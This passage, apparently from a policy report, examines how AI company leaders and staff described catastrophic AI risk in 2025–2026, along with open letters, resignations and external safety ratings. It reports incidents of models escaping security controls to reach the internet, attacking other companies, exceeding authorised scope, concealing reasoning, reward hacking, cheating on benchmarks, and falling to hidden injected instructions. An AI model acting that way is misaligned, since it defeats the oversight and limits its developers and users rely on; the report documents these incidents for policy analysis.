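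Zuckerberg replied that each company could slow itself down. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out that this put him closer to Huang, who had said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". But Meta's Alexandr Wang called a race towards AI that improves itself one of the riskiest ways people could lose control (Asianet Newsable, *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). Meta and Anthropic therefore agreed that such a race was one of the most dangerous things a developer could take part in, but disagreed about whether companies should slow down together to avoid it.

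### Where they stood in December

By the start of December, Altman and Amodei wanted stricter limits than they had asked for in September. Altman told an interviewer that it "would be very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). On 30 November, OpenAI promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Altman also proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed people. This revived part of OpenAI's 2023 proposal, although the earlier limit was on the yearly rate of growth.

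On the same day, Amodei asked for legislation that included speed limits and mandatory testing. He wanted it to set a minimum that individual states could exceed, without weakening companies' liability for harm. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points but complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely.

Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported on 2 December that Musk thought there was always a chance that a natural disaster, a world war or AI would bring humanity close to extinction.

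| Date | Leader | Hazard named | Probability | Remedy | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Extinction | None | Make it a global priority | The public |
| Early 2025 | Amodei | Biological weapons; a Chinese lead | None | Export controls and company safeguards | A foreign policy think tank |
| May 2025 | Altman | Losing the technology race | None | No prior government approval | US senators |
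| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Safety concerns, briefly | None | Care over which models to publish | The public |
| July 2026 | Musk | Catastrophe caused by AI | 10–20% | None; he saw no way to stop AI | The Economist |
| July to September 2026 | Hassabis | Cyber, nuclear and biological dangers | None | A standards body able to slow the industry | Policymakers and the industry |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism | None | Slower progress, with outside evaluators | The industry and governments |
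| September 2026 | Musk | AI seizing military systems | None | Rivals test one another's models | The All-In Summit, a conference |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | A race to self-improving AI | None | Each company restrains itself | Followers on X |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Loss of control and misuse | None; rejects a fixed figure | Speed limits in law | Legislators and the public |
| November 2026 | Altman | AI beyond human control | None | Limits on how far AI exceeds people | The public |
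| December 2026 | Musk | Disaster, war or AI | None | None reported | Tablet magazine |

Some leaders may appear to have changed their minds when they only discussed a different subject with a different audience. Altman spoke about the AI race to senators who wanted to win it, and Amodei spoke about China to people who study foreign policy. A content analysis could help distinguish changes of mind from changes of subject. Researchers would collect everything each leader said over a period, because a dozen prominent statements can't show how often a leader raised or omitted a danger. Several people would independently classify the hazards and remedies, and the researchers would compare statements made to similar audiences.

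### Why the probabilities can't be compared

News reports differ on what Musk's figure refers to. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) gives it as the chance of a catastrophe or "severe outcome". In TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Senator Cruz gives it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. These are different events, since AI could kill a hundred million people without destroying humanity.

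In the same interview with The Economist, Musk predicted that humans would "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years". He also thought abundance for everyone was the more likely outcome. So he doesn't seem to count losing control to AI as a catastrophe in itself, whereas Altman does. If Musk used Altman's definition, his estimate would presumably be far above 20 per cent, even if his expectations about AI stayed the same.

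At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. This is slightly higher than Musk's estimate, but it could include outcomes in which nobody dies, such as AI helping a dictator to stay in power for ever.

The time span of an estimate also makes a large difference. IBTimes UK reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at roughly 10 per cent over three decades, or about 0.35 per cent a year if the chance were the same each year. Musk's estimate has no clear end date. If it covered ten years, it would equal between 1 and 2.2 per cent a year, three to six times Hinton's rate, even though the two headline figures are similar.

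Finally, a forecast depends on what people do. Suppose c is the chance that developers are careful. The overall risk is then:

P(catastrophe) = c × P(catastrophe if careful) + (1 − c) × P(catastrophe if careless)

If the risk is 1 per cent with care and 30 per cent without it, and the two cases are equally likely, the total risk is 15.5 per cent. Someone who believed this could say either that the risk is about 15 per cent or that the right choices would make it very small. Amodei made the second kind of claim in November 2026, which doesn't contradict his earlier figure of 25 per cent or show that he had become more optimistic.

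The companies would have to agree on the event, the period and the safeguards they were assuming before a common standard could average such numbers.

### Why the statements changed

If new evidence changed the leaders' minds, their views should have shifted soon after they learned something alarming, and people looking at the same facts should have shifted in the same direction. The timing fits Amodei, who says that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack persuaded him over the summer of 2026. Later evidence supports him on the pace of progress. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that this was largely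 due to help from AI.

But Zuckerberg still opposed a common slowdown, even though he also knew about the attack and a Meta model had attacked a real company during a test. Musk gave the same estimate of 10 to 20 per cent in March 2025 and July 2026, although models had improved greatly in between. Evidence explains the leaders' positions least well in 2025, when Amodei thought models were getting close to helping novices make weapons. The facts therefore gave Altman no obvious reason to want less oversight.

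Commercial and political incentives explain that year better. Leaders following these incentives would tell governments and investors what they want to hear, and the White House wanted to stay ahead of China. But Amodei spent 2025 arguing with members of the government and the head of Nvidia. In September 2026, some leaders called for a slowdown against President Trump's wishes, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

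Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a sceptical programmer, argues for a commercial motive. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October told investors that it had delayed training a new model, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. WPXI reports that the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. A major index was adding the company that afternoon and index funds had to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, as Tech Trenches concedes. Anthropic had also raised its $81 billion by then. But the blog is right that a delay is weak evidence of sacrifice if investors think it will cost the company little.

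Competition for staff is harder to observe. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

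If competition for staff drives the statements, leaders should speak up when researchers are unhappy, and rivals should copy practices that recruits know about. Both happened in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace development, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. ABC News notes that the leaders' agreement in September followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger. Within days, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators. But Meta also needs skilled researchers, and its chief executive rejected the slowdown. Employees and leaders had also seen the same incidents, so both groups may have been reacting to the evidence.

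Company leaders' positions seem to have changed mostly because of politics in 2025 and mostly because of evidence in 2026. Recruitment may explain why OpenAI copied one measure so quickly, but it doesn't explain why the leaders' positions changed.

### What the companies gave up

Pausing work or delaying a release is better evidence that a company believes in catastrophic risk than a speech is, provided that a company without that belief wouldn't have done the same. OpenAI took several such steps in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got around security controls and reached the internet. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI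 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Business Today adds that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

Each of these decisions delayed OpenAI's work, but a company unconcerned about human extinction might have made most of them. A model that breaks out of its test environment can expose its developer to lawsuits and frighten its customers. The shelved release comes closest to a sacrifice for safety, because OpenAI acted on a test result rather than on harm the model had done. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions.

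Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that its commitments "have held up pretty well". In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most.

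Nine months later, with rivals close behind, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up nearly half of it.

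This delay is better evidence of concern than OpenAI's September pause, because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing two on 9 November. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, but Landymore notes that Amodei had called for 60 days. An evaluator with employee-level access could check both the delay and the 14-day wait if Anthropic showed them the training schedule.

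The voluntary delay doesn't restore the pledge Anthropic removed in February. Competitors and the public can learn from a pledge what a company will do even when it would rather not, but the delay shows them only what Anthropic was willing to do that month.

Leaders' sacrifices for safety also don't correspond to how much they warn about catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg accepted the delay to Muse but still opposes a shared slowdown. A company can be willing to make sacrifices for safety without wanting its rivals to help decide how large they should be.

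### Musk and xAI

Musk's warnings are the hardest to reconcile with his company's conduct. IBTimes UK reports that he compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and called it a greater threat than nuclear weapons in 2018. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 so that someone would develop advanced AI responsibly. He later started xAI, which trains the Grok models, and invested heavily in its computing power.

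In July 2026 he said he couldn't "see any way to really stop this incredible momentum". If that were true, one more developer might add little to the danger, and one worried about the risks might do some good. Amodei has long defended Anthropic similarly. But the argument only works if the worried developer is more careful than the others and its presence doesn't lead them to speed up.

Two months later Musk agreed that development should slow down, which assumes that people can influence its pace after all. He told the All-In Summit that an AI system might take over military systems and order a nuclear launch, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. He wanted the leading companies to start testing one another's new models before release as soon as possible, and thought China might agree to take part. xAI would have to let competitors examine its models,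 but Musk was proposing this for all the companies together. Amodei, by contrast, had committed his own company before anyone else agreed, and Altman had promised to follow.

That same week, Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. He may believe that xAI has to stay at the frontier to have any influence over safety. Others would have more reason to think he believes this if he let evaluators work inside the company or, as OpenAI did, delayed a model when a test went badly. He could do either without giving up the expansion or waiting for his rivals.

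## What staff believe, and how far they differ from their leaders

Chief executives speak for the developers, but the staff who train and test the models may see the danger differently. If staff at rival companies agree with each other, they could supply some of the peer criticism that self-regulation is thought to need, even while their leaders disagree. Nobody has measured staff views well, so the evidence comes mostly from letters, leaks and resignations.

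### What surveys have asked

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers should do about safety. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that 51 replied (55.4 per cent). Respondents rated 50 statements, some of them optional, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". "AGI labs" meant companies trying to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work, along with Microsoft and Meta.

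On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement. Company employees agreed most, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. But the researchers had chosen people who knew about AI safety and governance, so an engineer who never thought about either was unlikely to be asked. The survey also can't be used to compare companies. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

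Respondents could agree with the statements and still disagree about the hazard. For example, most thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Someone who expected developers to detect them within a year could agree with that as strongly as someone who expected they never would.

Respondents were least keen on developers notifying rivals before releasing a model, avoiding big jumps in capability, and letting rivals' researchers scrutinise a model before release. Average scores for all three were still positive. But notifying rivals and admitting their researchers would both open a company to its competitors, which nuclear utilities accepted when they lent staff to inspect one another's plants.

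No known survey from 2025 or 2026 compares staff across the developers. AI Impacts surveyed the wider field in December 2024, and about a tenth of the people it approached replied. Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Neither survey was designed to sample developers' employees.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It found interviewees through its own contacts,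 people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

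On the first day, the public list had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison. People from Microsoft, Amazon, Thinking Machines and Mistral also signed, but Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff who signed the statement had their leaders' support. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

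At Meta, the letter did expose a difference between staff and Zuckerberg. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the letter, which said that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg argued that every developer can already go as slowly as safety requires. A Meta employee could want the tools as insurance and still oppose using them now, but could not easily agree with both the letter and Zuckerberg about the pressure on companies.

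The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers also disagreed with one another. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

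Some of the widest differences were among staff at Anthropic. Jeremy Hadfield wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Luke Bennett thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, complained that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and that the signatures it gained justified it.

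### How much support the signatures show

Andrew Trask, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The first four columns below give his figures. The last gives the proportion of supporters who signed, assuming exactly half of each workforce agreed with the letter.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Share of supporters who signed, if half the staff agreed |
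|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.3% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that only 4 per cent of these employees wanted the tools. If nobody signs without agreeing, then:

share who signed = share who agree × chance that someone who agrees signs

The share of supporters who signed can't be more than 1, so at least 4.2 per cent of employees agreed with the letter. If one supporter in ten signed, 42 per cent agreed. If one in twenty did, 83 per cent agreed. The signatures alone don't show which case is right, because employees who opposed the letter and employees who hadn't heard of it are both simply missing from the list.

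The count covers only the first day, and the list kept growing. Some supporters may have feared that signing would hurt their careers, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Others may not have signed because they wanted a stronger letter.

The shares are also a poor guide to which company's staff worry most. Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, but the same level of agreement could produce that gap, as the last column shows. An employee whose chief executive has signed takes less of a risk by signing, and may even sign to please him, in which case Anthropic's figure isn't strictly a minimum for the share of staff who agree. Google's figure may be too high, because the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signers included people elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business.

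Even a perfect count of signatures would give only the minimum number of people who support preparing to slow down. Hadfield's comment shows that people could sign without thinking a slowdown was needed.

### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over models more capable than any the companies had released. Axios based its report on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some of them thought researchers could still fix the problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Daily Sabah adds that people also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

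The sources' main technical worries were models that concealed their reasoning and reward hacking, which models can learn when developers train them by rewarding completed tasks. Some staff also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said executives were losing sight of the scale of the risk, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report contained no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

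Anthropic's answer is a substantial concession to the worried employees, because an unreleased model can still attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did. But neither company said it would stop training, which the most worried employees wanted.

The large number of sources makes it likely that the dispute was real, but it can't show how common each view was. Two dozen people would be about 0.15 per cent of the two companies' combined staff by Trask's headcounts, and people content with their employer have less reason to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the sources worked on the models they described.

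### Who resigns, and who never joins

Employees have objected in public for years. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to The Hill. A year later, Axios counted at least ten people who had left leading companies over the risks, according to Afisha Daily.

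The best-known resignation came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

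If Coxon is right, the two workforces differ over how dangerous AI is but act in much the same way. His is one of the few direct comparisons available, but it is the opinion of one man who had left both companies.

Two of his former colleagues supported him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That would count against the idea that engineers are frightened and their bosses complacent. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed the letter, which seems to fit Marks's remark. But he also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people,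 which would produce the same pattern.

People choose their employers partly by their views about risk, and this distorts the evidence from resignations. Anthropic began with such a choice, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded their own company. People who think building frontier AI is indefensible probably never apply to a developer, and those who do apply may prefer the company whose leaders' views seem closest to their own. Staff and leaders at each company will therefore tend to agree, even if neither has persuaded the other.

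Departures also make a company look more united. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and 100 of them resign, a staff survey would find 20 per cent dissenting before the resignations and 11 per cent afterwards, although nobody had changed their mind. A resignation over risk is evidence of disagreement when it happens, but later staff surveys leave out the person who resigned.

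Whether staff leave a company also depends on more than how dangerous they think AI is. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If nobody leaves a company, its staff may feel safe, or they may be terrified and think they can do the most good from inside.

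### Whether safety researchers agree across companies

Safety researchers at rival companies talk to each other. After the Hugging Face attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a republished New York Times report based on accounts from a dozen employees. Some have since formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". In an earlier dispute over military AI, Google and OpenAI employees wrote a joint letter arguing that the government's pressure on their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

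They also describe the hazard in similar terms. Besides Hubinger at Anthropic and Nanda at DeepMind, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, wrote in a statement accompanying the letter that superhuman AI might arrive within 3 to 10 years and that the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready. His view is much closer to Hubinger's than to Zuckerberg's.

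At Anthropic and OpenAI, though, executives say much the same things as their staff. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly is no more reassuring than Hubinger's figure, even allowing for the different outcomes they had in mind. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Anthropic's employees spoke up only days after Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given similar warnings. Researchers and executives at these two companies seem to disagree mostly about what to do if competitors carry on. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement and could simply stop.

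The researchers' agreement may also be less independent than it looks. Irving and Coxon each worked for two of the companies, and people who move between employers take their beliefs with them. Researchers who chose safety work because they feared AI would probably agree about the danger wherever they worked. A useful survey would ask safety researchers, other engineers and executives at each company the same questions. If safety researchers at OpenAI and Meta agreed more with each other than with their own executives, profession would matter more than employer.

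That result would help anyone trying to build an inspectorate like INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities because a visiting engineer and the plant's own staff recognised the same faults. Safety researchers from rival developers might also recognise the same faults, even if their chief executives could not agree on why those faults mattered.

But INPO's inspectors had an institute behind them, and chief executives had to answer to their peers for its grades. AI safety researchers have no such body, so their main leverage is that their employers need them. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, urged those who stayed to think about how to use that leverage. They may not have it for long, because the automation they warned about in July could replace much of their work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote when he signed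 the letter that models were doing more of his team's work every month.

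## Measuring and comparing safety culture across companies

Letters and resignations show only the views of employees who choose to speak. Nuclear plant operators and airlines measure their safety culture to try to learn what other employees think. The same methods could show whether engineers at one AI developer find it harder to report a fault than engineers at another.

### Where the idea came from

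The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. A reactor at the nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, had exploded during a test that April. The operators had switched off several safety systems, and the reactor's design made it unstable at low power. In 1991 the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". In 1992 it revised its account of the accident, putting less blame on the operators and more on the design. It also found that safety culture had been poor throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

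Defining safety culture as giving safety issues the attention they warrant is hard to apply to AI developers, who disagree about how significant some of the issues are. An engineer who thinks loss of control is unrealistic could ignore it completely and still believe he was giving it the attention it warranted. But an assessor can measure much of a company's safety culture without settling that dispute, for example by finding out whether staff report faults and how the company treats those who do.

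### Surveys, observers and confidential reports

Nuclear assessors combine anonymous surveys with interviews, observation of ordinary work, and the plant's own records of faults, because each method can mislead. For example, if 90 per cent of staff say they always report problems but the plant recorded only three reports all year, either the plant had very few problems or the survey answers are wrong.

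Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that people don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Some airlines let trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record the crew's errors, and agree not to discipline anyone for them. In this kind of system, a rise in reports may be good news, because people may be hiding less.

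One well-tested survey, the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, began in aviation. The psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues had developed questionnaires for airline crews, and they adapted one for hospitals. In 2006 Bryan Sexton, Helmreich and others published results from more than 10,000 staff in 203 wards, operating theatres and other clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. The questionnaire has six scales:

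| Scale | Sample item, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Teamwork climate | It is difficult to speak up here if I see a problem with patient care |
| Safety climate | I would feel safe being treated here as a patient |
| Perceptions of management | Management supports my daily efforts |
| Job satisfaction | I like my job |
| Working conditions | This hospital trains new staff well |
| Stress recognition | When my workload is excessive, my performance suffers |

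Staff answer each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Where agreement is bad news, as with the item on speaking up, researchers reverse the answer, so that a 2 becomes a 4. A person's score on a scale is then:

score = 25 × (average answer − 1)

Scores run from 0 to 100, and 75 or more counts as positive. Researchers often report the percentage of staff in a unit with positive scores, because an average doesn't show whether staff are divided. Suppose everyone in one team of 20 scores 70, while in another team ten people score 100 and ten score 40. Both teams average 70, but 0% of the first team and 50% of the second have positive scores. The second team may be divided because one manager welcomes bad news and another punishes it.

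Some evidence links good scores on safety culture surveys to safe operation, though good scores don't guarantee it. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at nearly all American nuclear sites and found that sites with better scores tended to perform better on several measures. They were less sure that scores could predict later performance.

An AI developer could adapt most of these items fairly easily. It might replace the one about being a patient with one on whether staff would be comfortable with the company's next model running the computers at their own hospital.

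### The AI Safety Index

No AI developer is known to have published such a survey. The most detailed comparison available is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies from outside. For the July edition, the institute collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

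The institute sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (0), in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Information sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as governance, with four.

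The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July of that year, allows a comparison over twelve months:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) | +0.25 |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) | +0.26 |
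| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.87) | |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | +0.10 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | |

The 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another. The C is probably right, since the institute rounded every other company's score down to the nearest grade.

Most of the changes are too small to mean much. All except xAI's are smaller than the 0.3 points between a C and a C+, and one or two stricter reviewers could produce a change of 0.2. Only four of the six reviewers from 2025 were still on the panel, and the institute had added four indicators since then. If the December 2025 edition is used as the baseline instead, only Meta's grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

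The fall at xAI is large enough to take seriously. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But xAI didn't answer the 2026 questionnaire, though it had answered every earlier one, so missing information may explain some of the fall.

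A company's safety framework can get a better grade even as the commitments in it get weaker. Anthropic's grade rose from C to B− over the year, and reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions, thresholds and risk tiers. Anthropic had meanwhile dropped its pledge to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, yet all three got better framework grades than in 2025.

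The index also assumes that AI poses a catastrophic risk, which is the point on which the companies disagree. Its indicators include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". A company that tested its models carefully but thought loss of control was nonsense would lose marks for that opinion. It would deserve to lose them if the institute is right about the danger, but a company that disputes the danger is unlikely to accept the index as a neutral measure of its conduct.

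### Rating models instead of companies

Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, rates how developers' models behave rather than what their leaders believe. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks. For one of them, Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios to see how often they cheated to get a high score. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

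On another benchmark, Google's models did best. Attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read, and within 15 attempts they compromised Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 per cent of the time. They compromised the most vulnerable model, one of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, 94.3 per cent of the time. Google's standing therefore depends on the hazard and on which of its models is tested, and an overall grade of C does not show this variation.

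The tracker is better evidence of how a product behaves than a published policy is, and Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself. But the tracker is weak evidence about culture, because a frightened, secretive team and an open, careful one could each build a model that cheats rarely or constantly.

### How close the ratings come to culture

The Future of Life Institute warns that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume their official documents are truthful. Most of its indicators cover what a company publishes, such as a safety framework, or what outsiders can test, such as how a model performs on a benchmark.

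Published documents provide some evidence about safety culture. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement. Employees at either company might reasonably wonder whether a warning would change anything. But if their executives always listen to warnings, the formal rules would hardly matter.

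One of the 37 indicators is directly about culture. It covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear, judged by past cases, gagging agreements, leaks and what leaders say about dissent. The institute considers it best practice for a company to have run at least one anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agreed with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The evidence it lists for the nine companies includes no such survey.

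The reviewers had to rely on scandals. They had several to consider at Google and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers counted the absence of reported retaliation in those companies' favour, while others thought there was nothing to judge. A company could have a clean record because employees trust its managers or because they are afraid to complain.

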